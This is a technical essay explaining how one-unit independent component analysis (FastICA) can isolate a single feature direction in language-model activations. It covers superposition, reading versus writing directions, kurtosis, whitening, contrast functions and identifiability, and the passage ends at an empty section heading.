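# Isolating single features in neural network activations with independent component analysis

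## What it means to isolate one feature

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating mixed measurements into the signals that produced them. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with the example of a room in which two people talk and two microphones record. Each microphone picks up a different weighted sum of the two voices, and ICA recovers the voices from the recordings alone. Researchers have since applied the method to brain recordings, images and word embeddings, and some now apply it to neural networks. In a neural network, the measurements are numbers computed on the way to the output, and the signals researchers hope to recover are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French". ICA usually returns many signals together, but its one-unit form returns a single signal, which is useful to anyone interested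 in only one property.

### Activations and the linear mixing model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it produces a vector of $d$ numbers, called the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, $d$ is 2,304, so a million tokens give a million points in 2,304-dimensional space at each layer.

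A feature is a property of the input that the network is assumed to represent, and its value varies from input to input. Statisticians call it a latent variable, and the ICA literature calls it a source. The definition of a feature is still loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three options without firmly committing to any.

The linear mixing model connects features to activations:

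$$x = As = s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2 + \dots + s_n a_n$$

Here $x$ is an activation (minus the average activation), $s_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current input, and $a_i$, the $i$-th column of the matrix $A$, is the direction of feature $i$ in activation space. If a text is in French and mentions a dog, its activation contains some amount of the French direction plus some amount of the dog direction. The feature values can be arbitrarily nonlinear functions of the text, because this linear model only requires that the directions, each scaled by its feature's value, add up to the activation.

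Nearly every method in this area assumes that activations are additive, meaning that the activation for a combined input is close to the sum of the activations for its parts. There is some evidence for this. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The activations for the two separate pictures summed to roughly the activation for the combined one. In ten further examples, summing activations beat a calibrated baseline, while summing raw pixels did not. However, ten examples from an image model are weak evidence for a claim about language models.

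### When directions have to overlap

Suppose the number of features $n$ is no greater than the number of dimensions $d$, and no feature direction is a linear combination of the others. Then for each feature there is a vector $w$ whose inner product is 1 with that feature's direction and 0 with every other feature's direction. The inner product of $w$ with an activation is exactly the feature's value.

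Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, $n > d$. A simple case is three features in a plane, with directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ that are unit vectors at 120° to one another. The inner product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. No vector $w$ can read only feature 1. Because $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0$, the inner products of $w$ with the three directions must also sum to zero. If $w$ has inner product 1 with $a_1$, its inner products with $a_2$ and $a_3$ sum to $-1$, so they can't both be zero. With $w = a_1$, the readout includes each of the other features at half strength with its sign reversed. If $w$ is instead perpendicular to $a_2$, still with inner product 1 with $a_1$, the readout excludes feature 2 but includes feature 3 at full strength with its sign reversed. Interference is the part of a feature's readout that comes from other features whose directions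 overlap with it.

No linear readout avoids this, though a nonlinear one sometimes can. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider the same three vectors with nonnegative feature values. If only one feature is active, its own readout is positive and the other two are negative, so setting negative readouts to zero recovers all three values exactly. If all three are equally active, the activation is zero, and no readout can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were often active, but stored more of them along overlapping directions when they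 were rarely active. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Finding a direction, reading a value, changing a value

Isolating a feature can mean finding its direction $a_i$, finding its value $s_i$ on each input, or changing $s_i$ while the other values stay fixed. Researchers often conflate these goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that distinguishes them. A decoder can recover a feature's values even when the data do not determine the directions, and a correctly recovered direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it.

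An example with two features in a plane shows the difference between a feature's direction and the vector that isolates it. Let the French direction be $f = (1, 0)$ and the direction for legal language be $l = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and they are about 53° apart. If the activation is $s_F f + s_L l$, its inner product with $f$ is $s_F + 0.6\,s_L$, so an English contract with a legal value of 1 scores 0.6 on French. The vector $r = (1, -0.75)$ has an inner product of 1 with $f$ and 0 with $l$, so its inner product with the activation is $s_F$ alone.

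So $r$ is the reading direction for French, the vector whose inner product with an activation gives the French score. The writing direction is $f$ itself, and adding it to an activation raises the French value by one. Since $r = 1.56f - 0.94l$, adding $r$ instead would raise the French value by 1.56 and lower the legal-language value by 0.94. Here $r$ and $f$ are 37° apart, and they coincide only when $f$ and $l$ are perpendicular.

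Neuroscientists ran into this problem first. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two sensors, one recording a brain signal plus a heartbeat and the other recording only the heartbeat. The best way to extract the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$. The second sensor gets a large weight because it cancels the heartbeat, so someone who read the weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that this sensor picks it up.

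They also give a way to get from one direction to the other. For a single reading direction $w$ with scores $y = w^\top x$, the writing direction is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

Correlating the score with each coordinate of the activation shows which coordinates move with it. If the features are uncorrelated and $w$ reads one of them cleanly, this gives that feature's direction exactly. The calculation needs only $w$ and the data, so it suits a method that extracts one component and never estimates the rest. The pseudoinverse of the reading direction alone is the same vector rescaled, so using it in the example above would still remove legal language.

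The gap shows up in real language models, where researchers "steer" a model by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models. The range ran from a direction tuned to separate positive from negative examples, with a correction for how activations vary within each group, to the plain difference between the two group averages. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In their main comparison, the best detector was never the best direction for steering, and directions nearer the difference of averages steered better. The same pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

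Haufe's formula predicts roughly this, because it converts the ideal detector into the difference of averages. But for sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of averages. This advantage shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for detection and steering.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the company Alomana. In Gemma 2 2B, they could perfectly separate questions about invented entities from questions about real ones, but a direction that detects the difference lay about 83° from the direction that makes the model decline to answer. Adding the difference of averages made the model fabricate more. I think this is weaker evidence about reading and writing than it first appears, because "this entity is invented" and "decline to answer" may well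 be two features, which need not share a direction.

### Excess kurtosis and the idea behind ICA

All of this requires knowing the feature directions, which are unknown in a trained network. ICA finds candidate directions by looking for ones along which the activations are far from normally distributed, because the values of rarely active features are distributed that way.

Excess kurtosis is a common measure of that departure. For a variable $y$ with mean zero,

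$$\kappa(y) = \frac{E[y^4]}{(E[y^2])^2} - 3$$

The fourth power gives heavy weight to rare large values. Subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a Gaussian, and dividing by the squared variance makes it independent of the units of $y$.

Take a feature that equals $+1$ with probability $p/2$, $-1$ with probability $p/2$, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is zero. Its square is 1 whenever it is active, and so is its fourth power, so $E[s^2] = E[s^4] = p$. Hence

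$$\kappa(s) = \frac{p}{p^2} - 3 = \frac{1}{p} - 3$$

A feature's excess kurtosis is 2 if it is active on 20% of inputs, 17 at 5%, and 97 at 1%. It is zero at $p = 1/3$, so a feature can be strongly non-Gaussian without this measure detecting it.

Mixing features together pulls the figure back toward zero. Any readout $y = w^\top x$ is a weighted sum of feature values. Scale the features and the readout to variance one, and write $c_i$ for the weight on feature $i$. If the features are independent, the squared weights sum to one, and the addition rules that Hyvärinen and Oja give for kurtosis yield

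$$\kappa(y) = c_1^4\,\kappa(s_1) + c_2^4\,\kappa(s_2) + \dots + c_n^4\,\kappa(s_n)$$

Fourth powers of numbers below one are small. An equal mix of two features has half the excess kurtosis of either, and an equal mix of $k$ features has $1/k$ of it:

| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | One feature | Equal mix of 10 | Equal mix of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 17 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
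| 1% | 97 | 9.7 | 0.97 |

This follows from the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent variables tend toward a Gaussian. If mixtures look more Gaussian than their ingredients, then a direction along which the data look as non-Gaussian as possible should pick out a single ingredient, so ICA searches for such directions. When $n \le d$ and the features are independent with positive excess kurtosis, the formula above confirms this, with a local peak wherever one weight is $\pm 1$ and the rest are zero. One-unit ICA climbs to one such peak and stops. The direction it returns, together with its scores on the data, is called a component, which may not match a feature.

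The argument leaves a feature's sign and scale undetermined, since doubling $s_i$ and halving $a_i$, or negating both, doesn't change the data. It also fails for Gaussian features, because two of them with equal variance along perpendicular axes form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. And because each feature has its own peak, the basic method doesn't determine which feature a single search will reach.

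### Other ways to get a direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. It uses only variances and correlations, so a high-variance mixture of ten features ranks above any single low-variance feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, which makes SAEs a natural choice under superposition.

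A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a named property. It targets that property directly, but someone has to supply the labels, and the direction it learns is a reading direction.

### Why anyone would want just one

Researchers often want to study a single property. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model represents that it is being tested. The paper builds one direction per layer from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, then uses these directions both to measure the property and to steer the model. Finding thousands of other features would have added little to that experiment.

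The other reason is the computing power and storage that SAEs can require. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It took 4–16 billion training tokens per SAE, about 20 pebibytes of stored activations, and more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They argue that a compact set of directions is often enough early in an investigation, and they found that the directions in public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random ones. This is encouraging for ICA but not very surprising, since SAE training rewards sparse values, which have high kurtosis. Liu and Han fit a whole set of components per layer, so their results do not directly test a search for a single one.

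Someone who isolates a single direction can't tell from it alone whether a "French" feature is really "French or legal". A dictionary also contains neighbouring features to compare the candidate with.

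## Extracting one component step by step

Early ICA algorithms estimated every component at once. In *One-unit Learning Rules for Independent Component Analysis* (1996), Hyvärinen and Oja pointed out that this is often unnecessary and sometimes infeasible. They gave rules by which one artificial neuron (the "unit") learns to output a single component. Most of these rules adjust the neuron's weights slightly after each data point. The fastest, which they later named FastICA, averages over a whole sample at each step. Hyvärinen then extended FastICA to other measures of non-Gaussianity, in work that includes *Fast and robust fixed-point algorithms for independent component analysis* (1999).

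The procedure is short:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean activation.
2. Whiten the centred data to get vectors $z$.
3. Choose a starting vector $w$ of length 1, usually at random.
4. Update it: $w^+ = E[z\,g(w^\top z)] - E[g'(w^\top z)]\,w$.
5. Normalise the result: $w = w^+ / \lVert w^+ \rVert$.
6. Stop if the new $w$ lies along almost the same line as the old one, so that their inner product is close to 1 or $-1$. Otherwise return to step 4.

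Here $E$ is an average over the sample, $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the cube or the hyperbolic tangent, and $g'$ is its derivative. The vectors $w$ and $-w$ count as the same answer because ICA cannot determine a feature's sign. Hyvärinen and Oja report that 5 to 10 updates are usually enough. The method also has no step size to tune, while the point-by-point rules can fail to converge if the step size is badly chosen.

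### Whitening

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which the data have uncorrelated coordinates of variance one. Let $C = E[xx^\top]$ be the covariance matrix of the centred activations, and write it as $C = UDU^\top$. The columns of $U$ are the principal directions that PCA finds, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variances along them. The whitened data are

$$z = D^{-1/2}U^\top x$$

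This rotates each activation onto the principal axes and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

The earlier example shows why whitening helps. The French and legal-language features had directions $f = (1, 0)$ and $l = (0.6, 0.8)$, about 53° apart. Suppose the feature values are independent with variance one. The activations then have variance 1.6 along the axis $(2, 1)$ and variance 0.4 along the perpendicular axis $(1, -2)$. Whitening shrinks the long axis by a factor of 1.26 and stretches the short one by a factor of 1.58. In the new coordinates, the French and legal directions are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, which are at right angles.

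This works for any number of independent features up to $d$, provided that no feature's direction is a linear combination of the others. When the features are scaled to variance 1, their whitened directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. A feature's reading and writing directions are therefore the same vector in whitened coordinates, and they differ only after conversion back to the original coordinates. With $V = D^{-1/2}U^\top$, the reading direction becomes $V^\top w$ and the writing direction becomes $V^{-1}w$. For $w = (0.71, 0.71)$, these are $(1, -0.75)$ and $(1, 0)$, the $r$ and $f$ of the earlier example. Anyone who exports a single vector from an ICA program needs to know which of the two it is.

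Whitening narrows the search for features but can't find them alone, because white data remain white after any rotation. It reduces the unknown $d \times d$ mixing matrix to a rotation, which has only $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters instead of $d^2$. This is why Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem. Extracting a single component then requires finding one point on a sphere.

They also recommend discarding the directions with the smallest variances at this stage, because whitening would multiply those directions, and any noise in them, by large factors. Having fewer dimensions also helps prevent overlearning, in which the search fits chance patterns in the sample. In the extreme case, when there are as many dimensions as activations, the search can find a direction along which one activation has a large score and all the others score almost zero. This direction has very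 high kurtosis but doesn't correspond to a real feature. However, discarding low-variance directions may also remove a real feature.

Whitening takes most of the computation. For $N$ activations, computing the covariance matrix takes about $Nd^2$ multiplications, while one update of $w$ takes about $2Nd$. In a model with $d$ = 2,304, whitening takes as much computation as roughly 1,150 updates. But every later search on the same data can reuse the whitening, so extra searches take little computation.

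### Where the update comes from

The score is $y = w^\top z$. Extracting one component means finding a unit vector $w$ that locally maximizes or minimizes $E[G(y)]$, where the contrast function $G$ is smooth and even, with derivative $g$. $G$ can't be quadratic, because $E[y^2] = 1$ in every direction on white data. With $G(y) = y^4/4$, the solution is a local maximum or minimum of kurtosis.

At a peak or trough on the sphere, the gradient $E[z\,g(y)]$ must point along $w$ itself. If it had any sideways part, a small sideways move would raise or lower $E[G(y)]$. So for some number $\beta$,

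$$E[z\,g(y)] - \beta w = 0$$

Newton's method solves such an equation by repeatedly subtracting the value of the left-hand side divided by its slope. Here the slope is the matrix $E[zz^\top g'(y)] - \beta I$, which would be slow to invert at every step in thousands of dimensions. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore approximate $E[zz^\top g'(y)]$ by the product $E[zz^\top]\,E[g'(y)]$. Since the data are white, this is just the number $E[g'(y)]$ times the identity matrix, and the Newton step becomes

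$$w^+ = w - \frac{E[z\,g(y)] - \beta w}{E[g'(y)] - \beta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $\beta - E[g'(y)]$ cancels $\beta$ on the right and leaves $E[z\,g(y)] - E[g'(y)]\,w$, the update in step 4. The multiplication changes only the length of $w^+$ and perhaps its sign, so it has no effect after normalisation.

Near a solution, the approximation is accurate in every direction perpendicular to $w$. When $w$ is a feature's whitened direction, $y$ is that feature's value, which is independent of all the others, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages in those perpendicular directions. The approximation is wrong only along $w$, and normalisation removes that error.

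This is why the method converges so quickly. According to the convergence proof in Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja's 2001 textbook, an error of size $\varepsilon$ shrinks to the order of $\varepsilon^2$ or smaller in one step, and to the order of $\varepsilon^3$ if the feature's values are symmetric around zero or the contrast function is kurtosis. Features that are either off or positive are not symmetric, so in a neural network the other contrast functions should converge at the slower rate.

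### A two-source example

For kurtosis, we can follow the whole search by hand. Since $g(y) = y^3$ and $E[g'(y)] = 3E[y^2] = 3$, the update is $w^+ = E[z\,y^3] - 3w$.

Suppose the French feature is active on 5% of inputs and the legal-language feature on 20%, with positive and negative values equally common. By the earlier formula $1/p - 3$, their excess kurtoses are 17 and 2. If we scale both to variance one and let $\theta$ be the angle between $w$ and the whitened French direction, the score is $y = s_F\cos\theta + s_L\sin\theta$.

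The French coordinate of $E[z\,y^3]$ is $E[s_F\,y^3]$. Expanding the cube gives four terms, and independence makes two of them zero:

$$E[s_F\,y^3] = \cos^3\theta\;E[s_F^4] + 3\cos\theta\,\sin^2\theta$$

Subtracting $3\cos\theta$ and using $\sin^2\theta = 1 - \cos^2\theta$ leaves $(E[s_F^4] - 3)\cos^3\theta$, which is $17\cos^3\theta$. The same calculation gives $2\sin^3\theta$ for legal language. One update therefore cubes each coordinate and multiplies it by that feature's kurtosis. Dividing the second coordinate by the first gives

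$$\tan\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{2}{17}\tan^3\theta$$

From 45°, an equal mix of the two features, the angle to French falls to 6.7° after one update and to about 0.01° after two. Other starts behave differently:

| Starting angle | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 6.7° | 0.01° | 0.0° | 0.0° | 0.0° |
| 70° | 67.7° | 59.7° | 30.4° | 1.4° | 0.0° |
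| 72° | 73.7° | 78.1° | 85.5° | 89.8° | 90.0° |

The legal-language direction is at 90°. The dividing line is where an update leaves the angle unchanged, at $\tan^2\theta = 17/2$, or about 71°. A search that starts below this angle ends at French, and one that starts above it ends at legal language. If the starting vector is uniformly random, the search finds French about 79% of the time.

The same algebra works for any number of independent features. Let $q_i$ be the weight of the starting vector on feature $i$ and $\kappa_i$ the feature's excess kurtosis. Each update replaces $q_i$ with $\kappa_i q_i^3$ and then normalises, which cubes $\sqrt{|\kappa_i|}\,|q_i|$ apart from a factor common to all features. Repeated cubing increases the ratio of the largest of these values to the others, so the search ends at the feature with the largest $\sqrt{|\kappa_i|}\,|q_i|$ at the start.

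This gives rare features a large advantage. The square root of the kurtosis is 9.8 for a feature active on 1% of inputs and 1.4 for one active on 20%. To reach the common feature, the starting vector has to align with it about seven times as strongly as with the rare one. The order in which features are found is therefore weak evidence of how much the network uses them. Because the starting vector affects which feature is found, a researcher who has a rough direction for a concept, perhaps from labelled examples, can start there instead of at random.

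All of these figures assume exact averages, but a finite sample gives only estimates, which are least accurate for rare features. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest a sample of, say, 1,000 points, which would contain only about ten examples of a feature active on 1% of inputs. In their own, much easier demonstration, they mixed three photographs and a noise image in four different proportions, treated each pixel position as a data point, and recovered all four images in an average of seven updates each.

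### Choosing the contrast function

The usual choices for $G$ are the fourth power, which gives kurtosis, the log-cosh function and a Gaussian curve turned upside down. They differ most in how they treat extreme scores. In the update, each activation $z$ has weight $g(y)$ in the average, and this weight grows very differently with the score:

| Contrast function | $G(y)$ | $g(y)$ | Weight at $y = 1$ | At $y = 3$ | At $y = 10$ |
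|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | $y^4/4$ | $y^3$ | 1 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Log-cosh | $\log\cosh y$ | $\tanh y$ | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian | $-e^{-y^2/2}$ | $y\,e^{-y^2/2}$ | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A single outlying activation can decide the result when kurtosis is used. Hyvärinen and Oja's textbook gives the example of 1,000 scores with variance one, one of which equals 10. That score alone contributes $10^4/1000 = 10$ to the average fourth power, so the excess kurtosis, which is that average minus 3, is at least 7 whatever the other scores are. Baloch, Krim and Genton (2005), in *Robust Independent Component Analysis*, also identify sensitivity to outliers as the drawback of kurtosis and propose replacing it with robust estimators.

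The alternatives come from information theory. Among all variables with a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Negentropy is the gap between a variable's entropy and that of a Gaussian with the same variance, so it is a natural measure of non-Gaussianity. It is hard to compute because it depends on the variable's whole distribution. In *New Approximations of Differential Entropy for Independent Component Analysis and Projection Pursuit*, Hyvärinen derived approximations to entropy that are more accurate and more robust than the classical ones. In their simplest form, they measure the non-Gaussianity of a variable $y$ by the square of $E[G(y)] - E[G(\nu)]$, where $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable.

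In the textbook's example, if the other 999 scores are Gaussian noise, the sample's excess kurtosis is about 9.4, the same as for a genuine feature active on 8% of inputs, so kurtosis can't be used to distinguish them. But with log-cosh, $E[G(y)]$ differs from its value for a Gaussian variable by about 0.02 for the noise and 0.15 for the feature. With the Gaussian function, the differences are about 0.02 and 0.21.

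The log-cosh and Gaussian functions are robust, but they can still find rare features because they respond mainly to values near zero, while kurtosis responds to the tails. A feature active on 1% of inputs, scaled to variance one, has a value of 10 or $-10$ whenever it is active, and robust functions give such extreme values little weight. But the feature is also zero on the other 99% of inputs, and a Gaussian distribution has far fewer values at its centre. The log-cosh and Gaussian functions should therefore lose some of their advantage when noise or interference spreads out the inactive values.

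Hyvärinen compared all three on simulated data in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*. He mixed four artificial signals with random matrices and added four outliers of size 10 at random places. Kurtosis gave clearly worse estimates than the other two, and the Gaussian function did slightly better than log-cosh. Outliers also distort the covariance matrix, and thus the whitening. When he computed the covariance without the outliers, the Gaussian function gave nearly perfect results. With real data, this is possible only if the outliers are already known, and four signals are very few compared with the number of features in a language model. Still, the ranking agrees with the weights in the table.

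The contrast functions also fail to detect different features. Kurtosis cannot detect a symmetric feature active on exactly one third of inputs. In general, a contrast function can detect a feature with value $s$ if and only if $E[s\,g(s) - g'(s)]$ is not zero. For this feature, the quantity is about $-0.16$ under log-cosh and $-0.29$ under the Gaussian function, so both can detect it.

Speed is a weaker reason for choosing between these functions. With kurtosis, the search is guaranteed to converge from almost any starting point if the linear model holds and the averages are exact. For the other functions, Hyvärinen proved convergence only from starting points near a solution. In his simulations, though, ten updates were always enough and no search ended at a wrong point, whichever function he used. Each update also takes nearly the same time with any of them, because the averages over $z$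 take far longer to compute than a cube or a tanh. Log-cosh is a sensible default for activations, and a second run with another function is a quick check for outliers.

### When the answer is unique

A search that converges has found a locally extreme direction, but this matters only if such directions correspond to features. The classical guarantee comes from Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, which defines ICA as the search for a linear transformation that makes the outputs as statistically independent as possible. Suppose that activations follow the linear mixing model $x = As$ and that

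- the feature values are independent of one another,
- at most one of them is Gaussian, and
- the mixing matrix $A$ is invertible.

Then the distribution of the activations determines $A$, except for the order, signs and scales of its columns. If there are fewer features than dimensions, it is enough for the columns of $A$ to be linearly independent.

*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* describes Comon's proof, which uses the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem, before giving a more direct proof. According to the theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian.

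To see how Comon's result follows, suppose that a second set of independent components explained the same activations. Each would be a weighted sum of the true features, with features and components all scaled to variance one. Any feature that two of these components share must be Gaussian, and at most one feature is. If two components did share it, they would be correlated, because no other shared feature could cancel its contribution to their covariance. So no two components share a feature. With as many components as features, each component must be a single feature, possibly with its sign reversed.

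Recovering all of $A$ requires the restriction on Gaussian features. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, note that ICA is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian, but that this result applies only when sources don't outnumber observations. They extend the theory to cases with more sources than observations, which is the situation superposition creates.

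Finding one component requires weaker assumptions than the full theorem. Only the target feature has to be non-Gaussian. If the others are all Gaussian, they stay mixed with one another but not with the target. The mixing matrix needn't be invertible either, as long as the target's direction is not a linear combination of the other features' directions, which is the same condition that allows a clean reading direction to exist.

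The kurtosis update needs less than full independence. The two-source calculation used only averages of products of four feature values, so it would also hold for dependent features whose averages matched those of independent ones. Uncorrelated features are not enough, however. Hyvärinen and Oja's textbook describes a pair of variables that takes the values $(0, 1)$, $(0, -1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ equally often. The variables are uncorrelated but dependent, since exactly one of them is nonzero at a time. A kurtosis search on these data ends at 45°, halfway between the two, because their sum and difference are independent, each being 1 or $-1$ at random. The search therefore finds independent components, but they are the wrong ones if the network's real features are the original two variables.

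The procedure returns a direction whether or not any of the conditions hold. Before ICA, statisticians already searched for such directions using projection pursuit, a technique for finding "interesting" one-dimensional views of complicated data. The least Gaussian views usually count as the most interesting because they can reveal clusters that PCA misses. Projection pursuit doesn't assume that the data come from independent sources. As Hyvärinen and Oja explain, the same algorithm gives independent components if the ICA model is true and projection pursuit directions if it is false. In the second case, the component may still be a useful summary of the activations, but we can't use Comon's theorem to justify calling it a feature.

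### Getting more than one component

If the first component isn't the wanted one, searching again from another random start may find the same one. In the two-source example, two independent random starts both end at French about 62% of the time. Keeping the second vector perpendicular to the first prevents this. On white data, the scores $w_1^\top z$ and $w_2^\top z$ have covariance $w_1^\top w_2$, which must be zero if the components are independent.

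Deflation extracts components one after another. Once there are vectors $w_1, \dots, w_p$, the search for the next one removes their part from $w$ after every update and before normalising:

$$w \leftarrow w - \sum_{j=1}^{p} (w^\top w_j)\,w_j$$

A researcher can stop after extracting any number of components, which suits exploratory work. Hyvärinen and Oja describe a test in which a person sat under a helmet of 122 magnetic sensors. The experimenters asked the person to blink, move their eyes sideways and clench their teeth, and put a digital watch a metre away. Nine components were enough to pick out two sets of jaw muscles, the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat, the watch and a noisy sensor. The watch appeared only after the experimenters filtered out slow changes in the signal. They could recognise the components because they knew most of the sources in advance.

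Deflation's weakness is that errors in one component carry over to later ones. Suppose the first search in the two-source example stops 3° away from the French direction. The second vector must be perpendicular to the first, so it ends up 3° away from the legal-language direction, however clearly the data indicate the right one. In higher dimensions, the errors in all earlier components affect each new one. The order of extraction therefore affects the results, and a poorly estimated component does the most damage when it is extracted early.

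Symmetric estimation avoids favouring any component. It updates a whole set of vectors in parallel and then makes them perpendicular together. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$, this step is

$$W \leftarrow (WW^\top)^{-1/2}\,W$$

If two updated vectors are 84° apart, deflation leaves the first in place and turns the second by 6°, while the symmetric step turns each by 3°. The symmetric step spreads the errors evenly, and its updates can run in parallel. But it requires choosing the number of components in advance and estimating all of them, so it isn't one-unit ICA, though it uses the same update.

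The first component from a one-unit search inherits no errors, but a feature that appears only as the fortieth component under deflation inherits errors from the previous 39. A new search that starts from that component's vector, without the perpendicularity constraint, can remove these errors. If the vector is close enough to the feature, the search converges to the feature's own peak in a few more updates.

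## What happens when features outnumber dimensions

The derivation of ICA so far has assumed at most $d$ features. Superposition breaks that assumption, which mainly undermines the step that requires components to be perpendicular to one another. A search for a single component doesn't use that step, so it can still find a feature's direction in many cases, but the score it gives is much noisier.

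### Where the method breaks

When $n > d$, the mixing matrix $A$ has more columns than rows. Its rank is at most $d$, so no matrix $M$ satisfies $MA = I$, and no linear map can recover every feature's value from the activations.

Whitening still produces white data, but it no longer makes the feature directions perpendicular. Let $b_i = Va_i$ be the whitened direction of feature $i$, with the features independent and scaled to variance one. The whitened data have the identity matrix as their covariance, so

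$$b_1b_1^\top + b_2b_2^\top + \dots + b_nb_n^\top = I$$

With exactly $d$ features, this equation forces the $b_i$ to be perpendicular and of length 1. With $n > d$ features, the $b_i$ can't all be perpendicular. Taking the trace of both sides shows that their squared lengths sum to $d$, so the average squared length is $d/n$, which is below 1.

The squared length of $b_i$ is also the share of feature $i$'s variance that the best linear readout explains, so these shares sum to $d$ across the $n$ features. In the earlier example of three directions at 120° in a plane, the share is two thirds for each feature. Shi and colleagues give the equivalent result in terms of error. For uncorrelated features of variance one, they show that the squared errors of any set of linear readouts sum to at least $n - d$.

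A full ICA fit restricts its components to perpendicular unit vectors in the whitened space, so it returns at most $d$ of them. For a network with 100,000 features in 2,304 dimensions, it would return at most 2,304 components, and even those could not all point along true feature directions.

### The kurtosis of a readout

The measure that guides the search survives superposition. The earlier formula for it assumed a readout of variance one, and the general version follows from the same independence. For any $w$, the readout is $y = w^\top x = c_1s_1 + \dots + c_ns_n$, where $c_i = w^\top a_i$ is the overlap between $w$ and the direction of feature $i$. Expanding $y^4$ gives many terms, but independence and zero means eliminate every term in which some feature appears only once or three times. What remains is

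$$E[y^4] = \sum_i c_i^4\,E[s_i^4] + 3\sum_{i \neq j} c_i^2c_j^2$$

Since $E[s_i^4] = \kappa_i + 3$, the right-hand side equals $\sum_i \kappa_i c_i^4 + 3\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2$. The variance of $y$ is $\sum_i c_i^2$, so

$$\kappa(y) = \frac{\sum_i \kappa_i\,c_i^4}{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2}$$

This holds for any number of features. Superposition only restricts which overlaps are possible, because the overlaps with the other features usually can't all be zero. These overlaps add to the denominator as squares but to the numerator as fourth powers, so many small overlaps reduce the kurtosis without creating a rival peak.

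### An example with 4,000 features in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose there are $n = 4{,}000$ features in $d = 1{,}000$ dimensions, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis 100. The feature directions have length 1 and are evenly spread, meaning that $AA^\top = 4I$, so the activations have variance 4 along every direction. The overlaps between feature directions otherwise resemble those of random directions.

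When $w = a_1$, its overlap with feature 1 is 1, so the squared overlaps with the other 3,999 features sum to 3. A typical overlap with one of these features is about 0.027, and the fourth powers of these overlaps sum to only 0.007. The excess kurtosis is therefore $100 \times 1.007/16$, or about 6.3. A random direction has typical overlaps of 0.032 with all 4,000 features. Their fourth powers sum to about 0.012, which gives an excess kurtosis of 0.075. The excess kurtosis along the true direction is thus about one sixteenth of the feature's own, but still 84 times that of a random direction.

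With too little data, though, the search can find a direction that scores higher than a real feature's. A whitened activation has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, here 31.6. If $w$ points straight at one activation, that activation alone contributes $d^2/N$ to the excess kurtosis, where $N$ is the number of activations in the sample. This equals the feature's contribution at $N$ = 160,000. With fewer activations, maximizing kurtosis can yield a direction that points at a single activation instead of a real feature, so log-cosh is safer there. In general, the two contributions are equal at about $n^2/\kappa$ activations, so 100,000 features with the same kurtosis would need 100 million.

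Even along the correct direction, the readout is noisy. The readout $a_1^\top x$ is $s_1$ plus interference with variance 3, so only a quarter of its variance comes from the feature. No other linear readout does better, because the whitened direction has squared length $d/n = 1/4$. Used directly to estimate $s_1$, the readout has a squared error of 3, three times the error of always guessing zero. Dividing it by 4 reduces the error to 0.75. Shi and colleagues show that for evenly spread directions, the errors before and after rescaling always differ by a factor of $n/d$.

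### Detecting the feature with a threshold

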